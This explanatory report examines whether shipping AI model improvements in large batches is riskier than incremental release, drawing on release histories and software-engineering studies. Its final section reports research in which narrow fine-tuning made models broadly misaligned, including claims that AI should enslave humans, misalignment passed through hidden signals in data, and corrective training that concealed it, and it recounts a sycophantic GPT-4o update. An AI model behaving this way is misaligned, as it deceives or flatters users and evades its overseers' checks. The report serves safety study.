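# Whether releasing AI capability gains in large batches is riskier than releasing them step by step

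## What batching a release means and how AI models are shipped

Companies that build large AI models release them in versions, as software companies do. Between versions, their staff finish many separate improvements, such as fresher data, better coding or a changed tone. A company can release incrementally, shipping each improvement soon after it is ready so that every release contains little change, or it can batch, holding finished improvements back and shipping them together. Batch size is the amount of change in one release. Software engineers have argued for decades about whether large batches are more dangerous than small ones, and the same question now applies to AI models, some of which reach hundreds of millions of people.

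### From training to release

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Pretraining is so expensive that developers do it rarely. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

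Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Engineers first train the base model to imitate ideal responses written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

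Batching happens at this stage, and even a routine update can be a batch. OpenAI's teams test many minor adjustments to the training process separately, combine them into a single updated model, and evaluate the combination. In the year after May 2024, the company shipped five major updates to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. Each involved new post-training, often with many adjustments at once.

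The candidate model then has to pass several kinds of check. Structured tests, called evaluations, cover its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Expert testers talk to the model to see whether anything feels wrong. Safety evaluations look mostly at the harm a malicious user could do, and a bad result can block the launch. In spring 2025 OpenAI also measured hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. After a failed update that spring, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

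OpenAI ran some tests only for larger releases. It checked whether models near the frontier of capability could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. For those models and for risky new products, it also brought in red teams, people inside and outside the company who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The depth of testing therefore depended partly on how large the company judged a release to be. This is a possible drawback of making many small releases, since a change that looks minor may get less testing.

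The last step before full release is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model while others keep the old one, and the company compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. A small first group that engineers watch for problems is called a canary. If the trial goes well, the company releases the model to all its intended users. If problems appear later, the company can return users to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

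Models with dangerous capabilities also go through a formal approval process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. By September 2026, OpenAI had added an earlier check, an alignment evaluation, described in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra. The evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and it can block even internal deployment, the company's use of the model for its own work.

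### Batch size, hold-back time and exposure

Arguments about releasing "slowly" or "gradually" often conflate three choices: batch size, hold-back time, and exposure. Hold-back time is how long a finished improvement waits before the public can use it. Exposure is the share of users, or the kinds of user, that a release reaches at a given moment. In a staged rollout, a developer raises exposure in steps, with checks between them.

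The confusion arose as the meaning of "staged release" changed. In 2019 OpenAI used the term for its release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. This delayed the full model and split one jump in capability into several smaller ones. Most leading models now run on their developers' own servers, and "staged" now mainly refers to who gets access first.

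GPT-6 Astra was a large release with a staged rollout. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 78.5% to 100% over the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on a test of scientific computing. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, showed a gain of only 60.9 to 61.2, so whether the release counts as large depends on the measure. A limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September 2026. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get it over the following days, and large companies had to switch it on for their staff. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model. The steps were only days apart for most customers, but the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities went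 first to a small group of testers.

By contrast, OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it expected to be "fairly subtle." The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began a full rollback that Monday. The update combined several changes, so it was not as small as OpenAI had estimated.

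OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) provide a cleaner example of a tiny change with wide exposure. On 10 January 2026, the company shortened the time its GPT-5.2 reasoning model spent on answers at two settings in ChatGPT, and accidentally also shortened it at a third, Extended. It restored the Extended setting on 4 February, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it than before for more than three weeks.

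Hold-back time can change without either of the others changing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 on the latest models it meant to release. *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. The company waited to finish the safeguards, not to save up further capabilities for the same release. A developer that holds nothing back can still have a large release, because a new pretraining run delivers its gains together.

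Exposure can even fall to zero and rise again. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that its Claude Fable 5 model launched on 9 June, that all access was suspended on 12 June and that access was restored on 1 July, with no new version in between.

In practice the three are often linked. Developers usually keep working while a finished improvement waits for release, so a long delay tends to produce a bigger batch. But a developer can still ship the waiting improvements one at a time. So evidence that a slow rollout reduces harm is not evidence about batch size, and a large release that went badly may have done so because it reached everyone in a day.

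### One developer, two schedules

A simple example helps to keep the quantities apart. Suppose that a developer finishes one improvement to its model on the last day of each month from January to June. It can ship six releases, each on the day the improvement is ready, or a single release on 30 June with all six inside. The improvements are the same and so are the users. If nothing goes wrong, people have the same model on 30 June either way. (For AI this is a simplification, because changes that go into training together can affect one another.)

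With six separate releases, the batch size is one and no improvement waits. A single release at the end of June has a batch size of six, and January's improvement waits five months, February's four, and so on down to none for June's. The waits total fifteen months, an average of two and a half months per improvement. With incremental release, users benefit from the improvements during those months and the developer learns from real use. But if January's improvement has a hidden fault, the fault could also hurt people for five months before the batch would have been released.

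Whether one schedule is riskier depends on several quantities, and they need not move together.

The number of failures is how many times a release needs urgent repair or reversal. It differs from the change failure rate, a common measure in software engineering, which is the share of releases that fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that six small releases each fail one time in ten and one big release fails four times in ten. The big release has four times the failure rate, but the small ones produce more failures on average, 0.6 compared with 0.4.

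The chance of catching a fault before release depends on how much testing each release gets, and six releases may have to share a testing budget that a single release would have to itself. If a fault gets through, the developer has to find which change or combination of changes caused it, which is called attribution. The incremental developer has one new change to examine in February, while the batching developer has six on 30 June.

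The number of people harmed depends partly on the quantities above. It is roughly the number of failures, times the share that testing misses, times the number of people each missed failure reaches before the developer repairs it, times the share of those people it hurts. A staged rollout can lower the third factor, so a failure in a large release that is carefully staged could harm fewer people than a failure in a small release that goes to everyone at once.

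The last quantity is how much time others have to adapt. Customers have to check that their products still work with the new model. Security teams have to patch the weaknesses it can find, and schools and regulators have to decide what to do about its new abilities. Six releases give these people earlier notice of most of the changes but interrupt them six times.

### How often two developers shipped in 2026

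Anthropic's and OpenAI's release notes show where actual practice falls between these schedules. Anthropic lists eleven model launches between Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. The list omits Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers to paying customers on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

OpenAI's notes for the spring include a May update to GPT-5.5 but no entry for that model's launch, so this count starts in July. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which covers the service other companies use to build on its models, lists launches of general-purpose models on 9 July, 3 September, 22 September, 29 September and 26 October. *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), from Releasebot, a site that collects such announcements, adds the launches of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

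| Developer | Period in 2026 | Launches | Average gap | Shortest gap | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 February to 7 October | 11 | 24 days | 6 days | 58 days |
| OpenAI | 9 July to 17 November | 6 | 26 days | 7 days | 56 days |

These figures count models launched together as one launch and leave out OpenAI's specialist models for images, voice, biology and cybersecurity. Both companies shipped a little more often than once a month, which resembles the six-release schedule, but each sells several lines of model at different prices, and a customer who stays with one line sees fewer changes. Anthropic's Opus line had five versions between 5 February and 22 September, with gaps of six to ten weeks, so a customer who stayed with Opus got a new model about every two months.

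Between launches, OpenAI made smaller changes to models already in use. Its notes and Releasebot's copies of them list at least a dozen from January to October, mostly to tone, response style or thinking time. One, on 25 September, fixed a fault that had made two models launched three days earlier worse at reading images.

Release dates and version numbers don't directly measure batch size. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, but the two could differ by few or many changes in training. A company that improves its models fast enough can launch often and still release large batches.

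### The question

The question is whether putting the same improvements into fewer, larger releases makes failures more frequent, harder to catch, harder to trace to a cause or harder for outsiders to absorb. The argument for small steps is that each release contains less that can go wrong and fewer possible causes to check when something does, and that the public meets new abilities gradually. This gradual exposure is part of the argument for "iterative deployment" in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. The argument for fewer, larger releases, and for proposals to limit the number of launches a year, is that thorough testing takes time and skilled people, so a developer that ships less often can examine each release more closely and give everyone else more time to prepare for the next.

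## Whether larger software releases fail more often

A developer who puts less into each release has to release more often, and each release can fail. Software engineers have collected figures on this for decades, but they are easy to misread because large releases will usually have a higher failure rate than small ones even if batching does no harm.

### What the figures would look like if batching did no harm

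Suppose each of the developer's six improvements in the earlier example has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, independently of the others. A release with one improvement fails 5% of the time. A release with all six works only if every improvement is sound, which has a probability of 0.95^6, or about 73.5%, so it fails about 26.5% of the time.

| | Six releases of one improvement | One release of six improvements |
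|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given release fails | 5% | 26.5% |
| Chance of at least one failure in the half-year | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Average number of failed releases | 0.30 | 0.265 |
| Average number of faults | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The batch fails more than five times as often as a small release, even though the developer made the same improvements with the same care, and the average total number of faults is 0.3 whether the improvements are released together or separately. Batching produces slightly fewer failed releases on average, because two faults in the same release count as one failure. If faults tend to occur together, for example because a broken test missed them all, the batch fails less than 26.5% of the time, but the average number of faults is still 0.3.

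So large releases can have a higher change failure rate simply because they contain more changes. The higher rate is evidence against batching only if it exceeds what the number of changes predicts, which would mean that an improvement is more likely to be faulty because it shipped with others. Likewise, OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in 2025 is little evidence about batching unless one knows how many adjustments that update and its successful predecessors each contained.

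Releasing changes in one batch creates no more opportunities for them to clash than releasing them one at a time. Six changes released together form fifteen pairs, any of which could clash. If a developer instead releases one change a month from January to June, each is added to a product that already contains the earlier ones, so the same fifteen pairs have formed by June. If each pair has a 1% chance of clashing, both schedules produce 0.15 clashes on average. The incremental developer also has to make every intermediate version work, including one in which February's change still needs a repair that comes in April, while the batching developer only has to make the final version work.

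Batching can add faults by changing how people work. Engineers may rush to get their work into a release when the next one is months away, and reviewers may skim a change that is too long to read closely. A longer interval could also remove faults if the developer spends it on testing, and the size of each effect can only be determined from data.

### Whether bigger changes are worse

A release can be large because it contains many changes or because it contains long ones, and much of the evidence concerns the length of individual changes. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry studied about two million lines of software from one part of the 5ESS, a telephone switching system that Lucent Technologies developed over two decades. They divided that part's history into 72,258 changes, each consisting of everything one modification request altered in one file. They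 counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines.

Under 4% of one-line changes were faulty, compared with nearly 50% of changes of more than 500 lines. But the long changes had far fewer faults per line. If every line had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, a change would need only 17 lines to reach a 50% chance of a fault. If faults fall at random, a 50% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of about 0.7 faults. Over 500 lines, that is a fault rate of 0.14% per line, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for one-line changes.

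Breaking a 500-line feature into 500 one-line changes would not necessarily make it thirty times as dangerous, because small and large changes may involve different kinds of lines. A one-line change may repair delicate existing code, while a long change may be mostly new code. Purushothaman and Perry found that, among the smallest changes, modifying an existing line caused a fault more often (nearly 5%) than inserting a new one (2%). Their method also has biases in both directions. It inflates the fault rate of long changes, which have more lines for a later bug fix to touch, and it misses any fault that shows up elsewhere in the program.

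The length of a change is also a poor guide to how costly its failure will be. Purushothaman and Perry cite an error, documented by the software writer Gerald Weinberg, in which changing a single character cost a company $1.6 billion.

Faulty patches to the Firefox browser also tended to be longer than sound ones. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, normally tested finished work for six weeks in each of a series of test versions, but it let urgent patches skip some of this testing. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) examined the patches that did so between September 2014 and August 2016. Depending on the version they went into, 7.9% to 8.8% of them introduced a new fault. The median faulty patch was at least four times as long as the median sound one, at 155 lines against 34 in the earliest test version and 108 against 27 in the version released to the public.

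Besides being longer, the faulty patches in both test versions tended to touch two modules instead of one, alter more complicated code and come from more experienced developers. This suggests that hard problems lead to both long patches and faults. If so, splitting the same work into shorter patches would remove only some of the risk. The medians also do not give a fault rate per line, so they do not show whether long patches were faulty more often than their length alone would predict.

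*Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016) found no correlation between the number of lines in a change and the quality of the software. The analysis left out changes of more than 2,000 lines, and most changes at Facebook were short, with a median of 33 lines across the company. But most changes to the 5ESS were short too (95% altered fewer than 50 lines), so the shortness of Facebook's changes cannot fully explain why the results differ. Facebook also ran automatic tests on every change before accepting it, which may have caught faults that long changes would otherwise have introduced. The researchers also measured quality differently, mainly by how many late repairs a release needed.

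Rossi and colleagues did find that a file at Facebook was more likely to need a late repair if more developers had worked on it, or if they had altered it more times, since the previous release. But batching itself may not have added to the risk. They describe the number of problems per file as rising in proportion to the number of developers, which is what one would expect if each developer's work carried its own separate risk.

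### What happened when companies released more often

The largest set of recorded failures comes from Facebook. Savor, Douglas and colleagues, in *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (2016), analysed the company's software, including its website, from 2008 to 2014. In those years the number of developers grew twentyfold and the amount of code fiftyfold. Employees logged over 4,750 failures and rated each by severity. The number of critical failures per month stayed almost constant as deployments grew, rising on trend by one for every 2,500 additional deployments. Low-priority failures rose in line with the amount of code the company shipped.

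This is good evidence that a company can release thousands of small changes without many serious failures, but weaker evidence that small releases are safer than large ones. Facebook's deployments increased largely because the company hired more developers, who wrote more code, not because it divided the same work into smaller releases. Savor and colleagues conclude only that frequent deployment did not prevent Facebook from maintaining quality as it grew.

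Facebook's phone apps come closer to a direct test. Developers added finished changes to a shared copy of the code several times a week. At fixed intervals, the company made a release from that copy, spent some days fixing it and shipped it. While Rossi and colleagues were collecting data, Facebook shortened the interval from four weeks to two for the iPhone and Android apps, and then to one for Android. Developers kept adding changes in the same small pieces, so the main difference was how many pieces went into each release.

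The team working on the apps also grew about fifteenfold, so a weekly release in 2016 may have contained more changes than a four-weekly release in 2012. But each switch would have roughly halved the contents of a release at the time. Rossi and colleagues found no jump at those moments in the number of problems serious enough to block a launch, the number of late repairs or the rate at which the apps crashed on users' phones.

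The Facebook study divided the numbers of launch-blocking problems and late repairs by the number of days in the release cycle. A flat line therefore means that a release with half as many changes needed about half as many repairs, as expected if batching does no harm. However, Facebook's release staff believed they had become stricter about what should block a launch, and the company built many new testing tools in 2015 and 2016. Either change could have hidden a modest effect of batching. The release cycles were also all short, and a change from four weeks to one provides little evidence about a release that contains a year of work.

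Until 2011 Mozilla took 12 to 18 months to produce a major version of Firefox, then switched to a six-week cycle. Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox before and after the switch. According to the summary of their work by Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues (2021) in *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?*, the rapid releases had no more bugs after release than the old ones, and developers fixed bugs faster, but users ran into serious failures sooner.

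Minor releases complicate the before-and-after comparison. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay* counts 104 minor releases alongside the seven major ones under Firefox's old schedule. With the minor releases included, the median cycle was 40 days before the switch and 42 days after it. The switch ended the very large releases but hardly changed how often users could get a new version.

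Da Costa and colleagues studied 72,114 reports of bugs and requested features and found that finished items took a median of 57 days longer to reach users under Firefox's rapid schedule, an increase of 54%. Under the old schedule, minor releases had delivered many fixes before the next major version. Contributors to Firefox and two other projects suggested that developers on a rapid schedule also spent more time polishing their work. So a company can release more often and still hold finished work back for longer.

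Jansen and colleagues tested the common worry that short release cycles leave no time for repairs, using 420 open-source projects whose releases came a median of ten days apart. Projects with longer gaps between releases did not fix a larger share of their bugs or fix them faster, and their bugs were no less likely to survive into later releases. These results concern how developers handle reported bugs and do not show how many bugs each schedule creates.

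The Dutch bank ING had fast and slow teams at the same time, which avoids the problems of comparing one period with another. *Releasing Fast and Slow* (Kula, Rastogi and colleagues, 2019) classed 433 of the bank's software teams as rapid, because they released at least every three weeks, and the other 178 as slow. Code measurements were available for 190 teams. Code from rapid releases broke fewer of the bank's coding rules (0.03 violations per line, compared with 0.05) and was less complex. Automatic tests covered an average of 57.5% of the branches in that code, compared with 43% in slower releases.

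These are measures of apparent code quality. Kula and colleagues had no data on the failures that the bank's customers experienced. Also, no one had assigned the teams to different release schedules. ING expected all of them to release quickly, and the researchers suggest that some had not managed it because of the nature of their application or their customers' strict security requirements. The slower teams may therefore have had harder software to write.

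Failure counts also leave out a kind of harm that small releases are especially prone to. Savor and colleagues describe how computing use can grow gradually over many small updates. In their hypothetical example, each update takes an additional 0.05% of a processor's capacity, which its developer can easily justify, but 100 such updates a week add up to an additional 260% after a year. No single release fails, and someone reviewing one update at a time has no reason to object, whereas a reviewer of one large release would see the whole increase at once. Facebook responded by telling developers about the problem and continuously monitoring the total.

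### Rushing to make the release

The clearest sign that batching makes work worse comes from Facebook's release cut-off days, when developers added noticeably more changes than on other days. Rossi and colleagues found that the larger the share of a release's changes that arrived on cut-off day, the more late repairs the release needed per change. Because this is a rate per change, the number of changes alone does not explain it. They think developers were hurrying and did worse work as a result.

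Longer release cycles give developers more reason to force in changes that are not ready. A developer who misses a weekly release waits only one more week, while one who misses a release that comes every few months waits months for the next. Rossi and colleagues credit the shorter cycle with reducing the rush. The Firefox evidence fits this explanation. When da Costa and colleagues asked contributors why the old schedule had delivered finished work sooner, some pointed to a rush to get work in before a release.

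Many ING developers on rapid-release teams told Kula and colleagues that short cycles increased deadline pressure, because the organisation treated each release as a push for more features. They described using workarounds, making poor choices in a hurry and having too little time to discuss design with other teams. Yet the same developers said that small changes were easier to review and that users gave feedback sooner, and most did not think rapid release was causing problems to build up in the code.

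The two accounts are compatible. Long cycles create fewer deadlines than short ones, but missing one has worse consequences. Which cycle length is worse probably depends on what happens when a developer's work is late. At Facebook, a late change went into the next release. Developers don't have that option, even with a short cycle, if managers have promised the feature by a certain date.

A company can also reduce the rush without releasing more often. In August 2015 Facebook moved the cut-off for its Android app from Thursday to Sunday, and it did the same for its iPhone app the following February. Developers added fewer changes on Sundays, and the releases needed fewer late repairs.

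### What DORA's surveys add

Much of the belief that small releases are safer comes from DORA, a research group, now part of Google Cloud, that has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that companies used to deploy software only once a year because deployments were so dangerous. The 2013 survey suggested that smaller and far more frequent deployments were more reliable.

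DORA measures what it calls instability by the change failure rate and the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made only because something went wrong. Both rates have the number of deployments as their denominator, so they favour teams that deploy often. In the example with six improvements, if each failed release needs one repair release, the incremental developer averages 0.3 repairs among 6.3 releases, a rework rate of about 5%. The batching developer averages 0.265 repairs among 1.265 releases, or about 21%. The incremental developer looks four times as stable on this measure, although the number of faults is the same.

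The 2025 survey, of nearly 5,000 people, sorted teams into seven types. About 40% of respondents belonged to the two types that delivered both quickly and stably, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. Some 15% of respondents were in teams that were slow but very stable, and 7% were in teams that were slow and highly unstable, so slow delivery apparently does not make a team unstable by itself.

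DORA also suggests that heavier users of AI report more instability partly because AI helps developers produce a lot of code quickly, and reviewers find large batches harder to check. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in the use of AI was associated with an estimated 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, DORA's term for how quickly and how often changes reach users. By 2025, heavier users of AI had higher throughput but still reported more instability.

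This explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis. To measure batch size, DORA asked how many lines the latest change contained, how many changes a team usually combined in one release and how long a developer took to finish a task. In teams that worked in small batches, AI use was associated with a larger gain in product performance and less friction at work, but a slightly smaller gain in how effective individuals felt. These results do not cover instability, so they do not test the explanation.

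Almost all of this evidence comes from people describing their own work at one point in time. In its 2025 report, DORA stopped describing its findings as effects and began calling them comparisons between people, to avoid giving false assurance about causes.

### Whether frequent release is the cause

If teams that release often do have fewer failures, at least three things other than batch size could explain it.

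Nobody can test and ship software by hand every day, so frequent releases require automation, which also catches faults. Savor and colleagues report that about 5% of Facebook's engineers, and 15% of those at the currency-trading company OANDA, worked on tools for testing and deployment. When Facebook's Android app went from a release every eight weeks to one every week, building such tools was most of the work. Rossi and colleagues credit the tools with the improvement in quality and state that continuous deployment brought no improvement of its own. In their view, continuous deployment was valuable because it forced the company to build the tools. A developer that releases twice a year could in principle build the same tools, but it would have less reason to do so.

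Failures can also make companies release more slowly. After several years of frequent releases, OANDA had a failure that cost it a significant amount of money within seconds. Senior managers at first wanted more layers of approval and a separate testing team. An investigation then showed that the company's automatic tests had caught the bug, but staff had ignored the result because the tests raised so many false alarms. The engineers persuaded the managers to improve the tests instead. If a company in that position had added the approvals and the testing team, a survey would show that it released slowly and had a history of failures, even though its slowness had not caused them.

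The last explanation is that teams with easier software can release it more often, as may have happened at ING. ING is a better comparison than most in one respect, because the bank had given all its teams the same automated system for testing and delivering software. Tools alone are therefore less likely to explain the difference between fast and slow teams. But the teams did not all use the system in the same way, and the outcome measured was the condition of the code rather than the number of failures.

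The study of Facebook's apps deals best with the three problems because it followed the same products and the same company through each change of release schedule. It found that release frequency had no effect on faults beyond what the number of changes would predict. Together with the other studies, it suggests that hurried work and changes too long for a reviewer to follow are riskier than shipping many changes together. Developers made thousands of changes to Facebook's apps each week, so a weekly release was large by that count, but each change was small and was reviewed and tested on its own before it was combined with the rest.

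A fair test would assign finished changes at random to a daily or a weekly release and count the faults per change. Facebook had most of what it needed to run such a test, because for years it offered both releases and its developers could put each change into either. But the developers chose the release themselves, and they increasingly chose the daily one. Savor and colleagues report that preference, but not whether changes in one release failed more often than those in the other.

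## What counts as a small change to an AI model

Each Facebook release combined short changes to text, which an engineer could review one at a time. An AI model, by contrast, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a round of training can shift nearly all of them slightly. A list of the differences would be as long as the model itself, and nobody could tell from it what the new version would do differently. Engineers can read what went into the new version, such as training data, reward signals and written instructions, but the size of a change to these inputs is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

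### Compute, scores and indexes

A model can improve even when its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, falls. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its predecessor, yet GPT-5 was better at useful tasks such as coding and search. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. New post-training methods then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training matches the performance of spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the old post-training. Any rule that uses compute to decide when a developer must test again could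 therefore miss a clear improvement in performance.

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, measures the effect of a change to a model rather than the effort behind it. But the same improvement can look large on one benchmark and small on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), shows why. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

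Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles, slope 0.21) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems, slope 0.08). A model that rises from 145 to 150 on the index should go from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML. Near 0% or 100%, even a large gain in capability hardly changes a score.

The index depends less on any single benchmark, but it is coarse. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. According to Epoch AI, when the index was new, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the length of task that models could complete. Gemini 3 Pro's uncertainty range is wider than five points, so the index can't reliably detect a small release.

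A general index can also miss a large change in one skill. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate cyber index. GPT-6 Astra, when released, showed a large gain in cyber skill but almost none on another composite index.

### Better models that fail on old questions

A fourth measure is the share of answers that change between versions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, answered the howler monkey, even though Qwen3 was about four points more accurate on average.

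One wrong answer may be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked three OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each. The questions covered specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. They counted a question as reliably changed if the rate of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the version labels at random, almost no questions met this standard, so the changes they found are very unlikely to be noise. Adding up their results for the three subjects gives these totals:

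| Upgrade | Questions improved | Questions worsened | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 92 | 56 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 67 | 77 | 144 |
| Both steps added together | 159 | 133 | 292 |
| GPT-5.4 directly to GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 69 | 165 |

Most of this movement does not show in the average scores. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, although performance reliably worsened on 8.3% of the questions. On the next step, knowledge rose by 1.4 points, while mathematics fell by 4.1 and following instructions by 3.9. The drop in following instructions almost disappeared when the scoring ignored small formatting errors. It would matter to a company whose software reads the model's output, but much less to a person reading it.

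Taking one larger step also led to fewer regressions in total. A customer who took both upgrades went through 133 regressions, while one who skipped GPT-5.5 went through 69, because answers to some questions got worse and then recovered, or improved and then got worse again. Both customers ended up with the same model, but the first had GPT-5.5's improvements in the meantime. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, so the share of answers that change in ordinary use may be lower.

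Some new model versions completely lose a desirable behavior that the previous version had. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models keep the small tests that programmers write inside a program's documentation. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in models that grade essays, and all five changed how severely the models graded. Agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

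Smaller gains don't necessarily come with fewer regressions. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more regressions when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. This is partly because a net gain is the improvements minus the regressions, so two models can have similar averages even if they differ on many questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on 2,000 questions, though results on 21% of the questions had reliably changed, for better or worse. This evidence is weaker than Xu and Wu's because Cacioli asked each question only ten times, and the number of regressions for a second pair of models could have been due to chance.

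Developers can't easily predict which answers an update will make worse. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs on open models, such as the new model's confidence and how much its probabilities differed from the old model's. The best sign varied with the task and the update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old model also failed on questions the new one would have got right.

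### Small inputs with wide effects

The clearest evidence that a small input can change a model's behavior broadly comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a limited set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. In addition, 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to coding were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

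One control experiment by Betley and colleagues shows why counting examples would not help. They kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for a reason such as teaching. Training on this version did not cause similar misalignment. They suggest that the model picks up the intent that the answers seem to show.

Other researchers have produced the effect with very different data. Betley and colleagues report rates of up to 40% after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used wrong answers in eight fields, including law and car maintenance, and found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reading the data may not reveal the danger. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals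 in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write number sequences and removed any containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

These experiments differ from typical updates. In the work Betley and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples notably reduced it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. The same researchers trained open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters twice each, from different random starting points, and the effect did not always appear both times. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) did find a decline in all four large models it tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen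 family.

Corrective training can also hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that researchers trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when its instructions resembled a coding task.

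A milder version of the same spread occurred in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant for one optional personality, "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. The reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins, and the habit also grew, at nearly the same relative rate, in answers without that personality. Staff and users noticed the habit without a drop in any test score to alert them.

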